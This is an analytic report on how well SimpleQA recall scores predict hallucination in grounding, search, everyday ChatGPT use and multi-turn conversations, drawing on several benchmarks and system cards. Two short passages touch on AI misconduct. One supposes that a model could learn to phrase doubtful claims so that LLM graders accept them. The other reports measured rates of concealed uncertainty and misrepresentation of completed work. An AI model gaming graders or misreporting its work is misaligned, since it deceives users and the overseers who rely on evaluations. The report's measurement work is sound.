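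The table shows six of the 15 models. All figures are percentages. The percentage of wrong answers is 100 minus the percentages of correct and declined answers.

| Model | Parametric: correct | Parametric: declined | Parametric: wrong | Grounding | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 22 | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 1.9 | 35 | 74.2 | 63.9 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 1.9 | 41 | 36.2 | 74.8 |
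| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 5.1 | 64 | 69.9 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16 | 58.3 | 67.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 | 14.4 | 70 | 43.1 | 67.3 |

OpenAI's o3 recalled more than three times as many facts as GPT-5 mini but did much worse when answering from supplied documents. Similarly, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored nearly 18 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, which uses SimpleQA's own questions, but about five points lower on Grounding. Someone choosing between the two Gemini models by SimpleQA score would have picked the weaker one for summarising documents.

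Across all 15 models, Parametric accuracy correlates at about 0.33 with Grounding and 0.50 with Search, a test of questions that often require several web searches. These correlations were also calculated for this report from the published scores, rather than taken from Cheng and colleagues. A correlation of 0.33 means differences in recall account for about 11% of the variation in Grounding scores.

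Fifteen models are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the Grounding correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, and even that assumes the models are independent, although several come from the same family. Removing o3 raises the correlation to 0.48, and removing o4-mini lowers it to 0.21. The Search correlation falls to 0.27 without Gemini 3 Pro. Noisy marking also tends to weaken correlations, so the true correlation between recall and grounding could be stronger than 0.33. But the results don't support replacing a grounding test with a recall score.

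Access to search doesn't remove the difficulty either. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with search gets 95.1% on SimpleQA. In their own test of conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, Claude Opus 4.5 with search had a hallucination rate of 30% and GPT-5.2 with search 38%. They required citations for factual claims outside coding, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the cited source did not support it. On the research questions, Claude cited a wrong or non-existent source for only 7% of claims, but for 29.5% the source didn't support the claim. These figures are not directly comparable with SimpleQA's, because a true claim with a bad citation counts as an error. But they do show that a model can answer almost every trivia question correctly and still misreport what it reads.

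### Caution may carry over better than recall

GPT-5 mini's Parametric score is low partly because it declined two thirds of the questions. It got about half of the rest right, not far below o3's 58%, and was wrong on only 16% of all questions, against 41% for o3. Across the 15 models, the share of wrong answers correlates with Grounding at −0.45, slightly stronger than the 0.33 for accuracy. The difference between the two correlations could easily be chance, but a model that avoids guessing on a quiz could plausibly also avoid adding unsupported claims to a summary.

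*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a training experiment that supports the same conclusion. Two small models were trained to be more careful. On short questions, a correct answer earned 1 point, an admission of ignorance 0.1 and a wrong answer nothing. On questions that called for long answers, the main reward depended on every claim having support. Figures below are percentages except in the last column.

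| Model | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: wrong | FACTS Grounding: answers with full support | LongFact: correct claims | LongFact: claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, before | 1.9 | 51.1 | 35.0 | 84.7 | 23.3 |
| MiMo-7B, after | 2.2 | 14.2 | 79.4 | 91.2 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 2.7 | 70.6 | 47.1 | 89.9 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 1.8 | 13.0 | 79.4 | 97.3 | 14.7 |

SimpleQA accuracy stayed near 2% while the models became much more reliable in longer work. The improvement was clear from the error rate but not from accuracy.

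The improvement came with shorter answers. On LongFact, Qwen3-4B's average number of true claims per answer fell from about 20 to 14, while false claims fell from more than two to fewer than 0.5. Wang and colleagues also trained the models on long and document-based tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that training on short questions alone makes models more cautious on longer ones.

### Separate abilities, and a better test

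SimpleQA's defenders can reply that weak correlations are a reason to keep a recall test, because if recall and grounding were closely correlated, one of the two tests would be redundant. Cheng and colleagues take this position and say that their four scores give the fullest picture when viewed separately. This is a good defence of SimpleQA as a test of recall, but it also supports the critics' main point. If the abilities are separate, a high SimpleQA score is not evidence that a model will summarise a contract faithfully.

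A decisive test would ask current frontier models for the same facts in several formats. Researchers would write new questions, keep them private, and ask for each fact on its own, in a natural request for a long answer, and with a document that contains it. Some documents would alter the fact, for example by changing a date, to show whether the model follows the text or its memory. Randomizing the order of the facts would settle whether the drop that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found comes from position or from harder questions. Graders would need to record omissions separately from errors, since an omission in an essay is often harmless.

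The test would also need many more models, or at least many versions of them. Even with 50 independent models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.33 would still run from about 0.06 to 0.56. Comparing each model's short and long answers fact by fact would be more informative, because a few thousand facts are enough to estimate how often a model that gets a fact right in a short answer also gets it right in a longer one.

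## Whether better scores came with fewer errors in everyday use

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with GPT-5, reports results for the same models on SimpleQA and on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 came in two main forms. One was gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers and succeeded o3, and the other was the faster gpt-5-main, which succeeded GPT-4o. All figures below are percentages. For SimpleQA, the share of questions a model declined to answer is 100 minus the other two figures.

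| Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: correct | 54 | 55 | 44 | 46 |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 46 | 40 | 52 | 47 |
| SimpleQA: declined | 0 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| ChatGPT prompts: answers with a major factual error | 22.0 | 4.8 | 20.6 | 11.6 |

Gpt-5-thinking scored one point higher than o3 on SimpleQA accuracy, a difference within sampling error, but its share of ChatGPT answers with a major error was 78% lower. Gpt-5-main scored two points higher than GPT-4o, and its share was 44% lower. Someone looking only at SimpleQA accuracy would have concluded that the new models were hardly more reliable than the old ones.

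SimpleQA's error rate reflected slightly more of the improvement, falling by 13% in the first comparison and 10% in the second, but ChatGPT errors fell far more. Most of the drop from o3 to gpt-5-thinking occurred because gpt-5-thinking declined to answer about one question in twenty, while o3 attempted nearly all of them.

### Checking the comparison

Better use of search is unlikely to explain the whole difference, even though the models could browse the web for the ChatGPT prompts but not for SimpleQA. The card also reports tests of long answers, using prompts from LongFact and from FActScore, a test based on biographies. On these prompts, gpt-5-thinking made more than 80% fewer factual errors than o3, both with browsing and without it, while its SimpleQA accuracy without browsing was almost the same as o3's.

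OpenAI's grader is a weaker part of the evidence. It was a language model with web access that looked for errors in the ChatGPT answers, and people who independently checked its claims agreed with only 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

Random grading mistakes can't easily produce a fall this large, however. Let *x* be the true share of answers with a major error, *s* the chance that the grader catches such an answer, and *f* the chance that it wrongly flags a good one:

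measured share = *s* × *x* + *f* × (1 − *x*)

If *s* is 80% and *f* is 3% for both models, the measured shares of 22.0% and 4.8% correspond to true shares of about 25% and 2%. The relative improvement would then be larger than reported, because false alarms add to both figures. The comparison would mislead if *s* or *f* differed between the models, for example if gpt-5-thinking had learned to phrase doubtful claims in ways that such graders accept. Outsiders can't rule this out without the prompts and answers.

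The improvement is also smaller for individual claims than for whole answers. The share of claims with an error, major or minor, fell by 65% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking and by 26% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main. Errors may have become less serious or more concentrated in a few bad answers, or the newer models may have made fewer claims per answer.

According to the card, the fast model answered most questions, and ChatGPT sent harder ones to the reasoning model. The 44% reduction in the second comparison is therefore probably closer to what most users experienced at the time than the 78% reduction.

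None of these caveats looks large enough to account for the gap with SimpleQA. The most likely explanation is that a model can make fewer errors in ordinary answers without recalling more facts, by leaving out doubtful details, checking claims while it reasons, or reading web pages more carefully.

The GPT-5 results show that everyday errors can fall while SimpleQA accuracy stays level. Accuracy didn't rise sharply in either pair, so the results don't show how a sharp rise would affect everyday errors. Gemini 3 Pro recalls much more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so running both on the same sample of real conversations would be a good test of whether the additional recall helps users. It could well help with questions about obscure subjects, particularly in products that don't search the web.

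### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI's later figures mostly show further improvement, though not with every release. The news site Aigazine gives results from the company's card for GPT-5.2, based on tests with thousands of prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The share of answers with a major error rose from 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking to 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

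GPT-5 Thinking's 7.3% is also about one and a half times the 4.8% in its own card, so the prompts, the grader or the model's settings must have changed in between. Only comparisons within one card are safe. Comparing GPT-5.2's 5.8% with the original 4.8% would wrongly suggest that the newer model was worse.

In May 2026, Jay Peters of The Verge reported two more of OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 Instant, the new default model in ChatGPT. The model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. In August, OpenAI found that answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, according to van Weelie (2026) in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol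 and GPT-5.6 Luna*. These reductions can't be multiplied together because they apply to different prompts, and the first two count claims while the third counts answers.

OpenAI has since made the flagged conversations its regular test. According to the July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, removes identifying details, and has new models answer. It then measures how often a model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often. Larger models tended to do better than smaller ones.

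These questions come from real users, which is a clear advantage over a trivia quiz. But OpenAI says the cases are meant to be especially likely to cause hallucinations and don't represent ordinary use. Users also report only the errors they notice, so a plausible false date in a biography may never enter the test.

Choosing cases this way also favours newer models. Suppose two equally reliable models each make a factual error in 10% of conversations, and their errors are independent. On a test made only of conversations where the older model failed, the newer model would err about 10% of the time and the older one far more often. How much this affects the comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.5.

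The same card describes another method that comes closer to a representative sample. OpenAI took the beginnings of real conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write the next reply, and used a model to judge the replies for various kinds of bad behaviour. The simulation predicted that concealed uncertainty would fall by 10% and misrepresentation of completed work by about 30%. It apparently also predicted more fabricated facts, which OpenAI plays down because the overall rate is very low and the judging model is less precise in that category. When OpenAI checked the method against GPT-5.5's actual traffic, the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so small predicted changes deserve little weight.

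SimpleQA has dropped out of the hallucination sections of OpenAI's system cards. The GPT-5.6 card doesn't include it there. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, the only heading under hallucinations is "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". The same is true of the October cards, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. This makes sense for a company that wants to know about errors its users meet, but the GPT-5 card of August 2025 is therefore still the best direct comparison of the two kinds of measurement.

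### An outside test with longer conversations

HalluHard, the conversation test by Fan and colleagues, independently evaluates some of the same models. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question asks whether a court can admit testimony about a mechanic's travel plans on the night before an alleged assault. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three rounds.

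In the three subjects that require citations, the judge samples five claims from each answer and checks them against the full text of the cited sources, including PDFs. For programming, it counts a whole answer as hallucinated if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The table shows the percentages for two models with and without web search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
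|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Claude's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2's by 29%. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Claude did slightly worse on programming, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

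Errors also carried over between rounds. In the three subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower. Each SimpleQA question starts a new conversation, so neither effect can influence the scores.

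HalluHard is closer to ordinary use than a quiz is, but its percentages don't estimate how often chatbots mislead people. Fan and colleagues chose hard, specialised questions, many of them written by a language model. The benchmark also requires a citation for every claim, which few users insist on, and a model without search has to supply those citations from memory. The averages combine error rates per claim with error rates per whole programming answer. The comparisons between models are more informative than the absolute rates.

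One such comparison roughly agrees with OpenAI's own measurements. From GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the hallucination rate on HalluHard without search fell from 64.8% to 53.8%, a relative reduction of 17%. In OpenAI's figures, as reported by Aigazine, answers with a major error became 21% less common between the same two models. The tests are too different for the closeness of these numbers to mean much, but it is some reassurance that the improvements OpenAI measured aren't just an artifact of its grader. HalluHard didn't include o3 or GPT-4o, so it can't confirm the larger gains that OpenAI reported for the original GPT-5.

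HalluHard's results suggest that a large lead on SimpleQA may bring only a small advantage in demanding conversations. Gemini 3 Pro answers 71% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, 16 points more than GPT-5 Thinking, but its hallucination rate on HalluHard without search was 61.9%, only about three points lower than GPT-5 Thinking's. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of two Gemini models would be, because models from different companies differ in many ways besides recall.

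SimpleQA's error rate isn't always the better guide, as the small GPT-5 models show. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% of the questions wrong and the even smaller gpt-5-thinking-nano 31%, compared with 40% for gpt-5-thinking, because the small models declined to answer more than half of the questions. On HalluHard, however, GPT-5-mini had a hallucination rate of 75.9% and GPT-5-nano 85.1%, both worse than GPT-5 Thinking. Ranking the three by SimpleQA accuracy gives the same order as HalluHard, whereas ranking them by error rate puts the best model last. The small models' tendency to decline short questions evidently didn't prevent errors in their open-ended answers. SimpleQA accuracy therefore reflected the difference between OpenAI's large and small models, even though it missed most of the improvement between generations.

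### Questions that SimpleQA leaves out

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested several leading chatbots on public information that people may act on. Its staff asked them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People, rather than a language model, marked the answers for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

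The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claim behind some of the more sensitive questions. But some gave outdated figures or policies as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations.

SimpleQA could not have revealed either problem, because it only includes questions with one unchanging answer. That rule excludes many questions where a chatbot's mistake could make someone lose money or the chance to vote. Full Fact's test is more realistic in this respect, but its 22 questions are too few for a reliable error rate, since each is worth about 4.5 percentage points. Asking each question 70 times shows how stable the answers are but doesn't cover more subjects.

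Real questions are often vague. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, both in full and with the subject removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions. Among the answers they attempted, the share that were wrong rose from 39.1% on the complete questions to 52.0% on the incomplete ones.

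Wrong answers as a share of all questions, the measure OpenAI uses on SimpleQA, fell from 38.5% to 34.5% because the models attempted fewer questions. The share of correct answers fell much further, from 59.9% to 31.8%. Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt, so readers would have had little warning. Sadi and colleagues removed more information than most people leave out, and a real conversation often makes clear who "this chief" is, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller. SimpleQA avoids this effect by making every question specific.

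### Getting the same question right every time

Full Fact also found a few clear failures of consistency, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer. A larger test from Google DeepMind, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), focuses on consistency. It repeatedly ran 544 easy prompts, written in groups of four closely related questions, on 18 models. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

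On single attempts, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to be right every time on a whole group, their average fell to 85.8%. Part of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent attempts all correct only about 89% of the time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first. He interprets its score to mean that it still gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong, but the score is for groups of questions, so the share of individual questions it gets wrong is probably lower.

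This is a useful warning for anyone who wants to run a simple automated task thousands of times, but it has less to do with factual reliability. Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the prompts test perception, logic and arithmetic more than knowledge. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions on which at least one of five models had failed in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on easy questions in general.

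### Why incident counts don't settle it

Lists of court filings with invented citations come from real use, but a count alone can't show whether chatbots have become more or less reliable. Suppose lawyers use a chatbot for 1,000 filings and 50 of them, or 5%, contain an invented case. If the error rate then falls by 78%, to 1.1%, while lawyers use the chatbot for 10,000 filings, the count rises to 110 even though each filing is much less likely to contain an invented case. Courts and opposing lawyers also find more invented cases once they start looking for them. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with a chatbot, including those in which nobody found a mistake.
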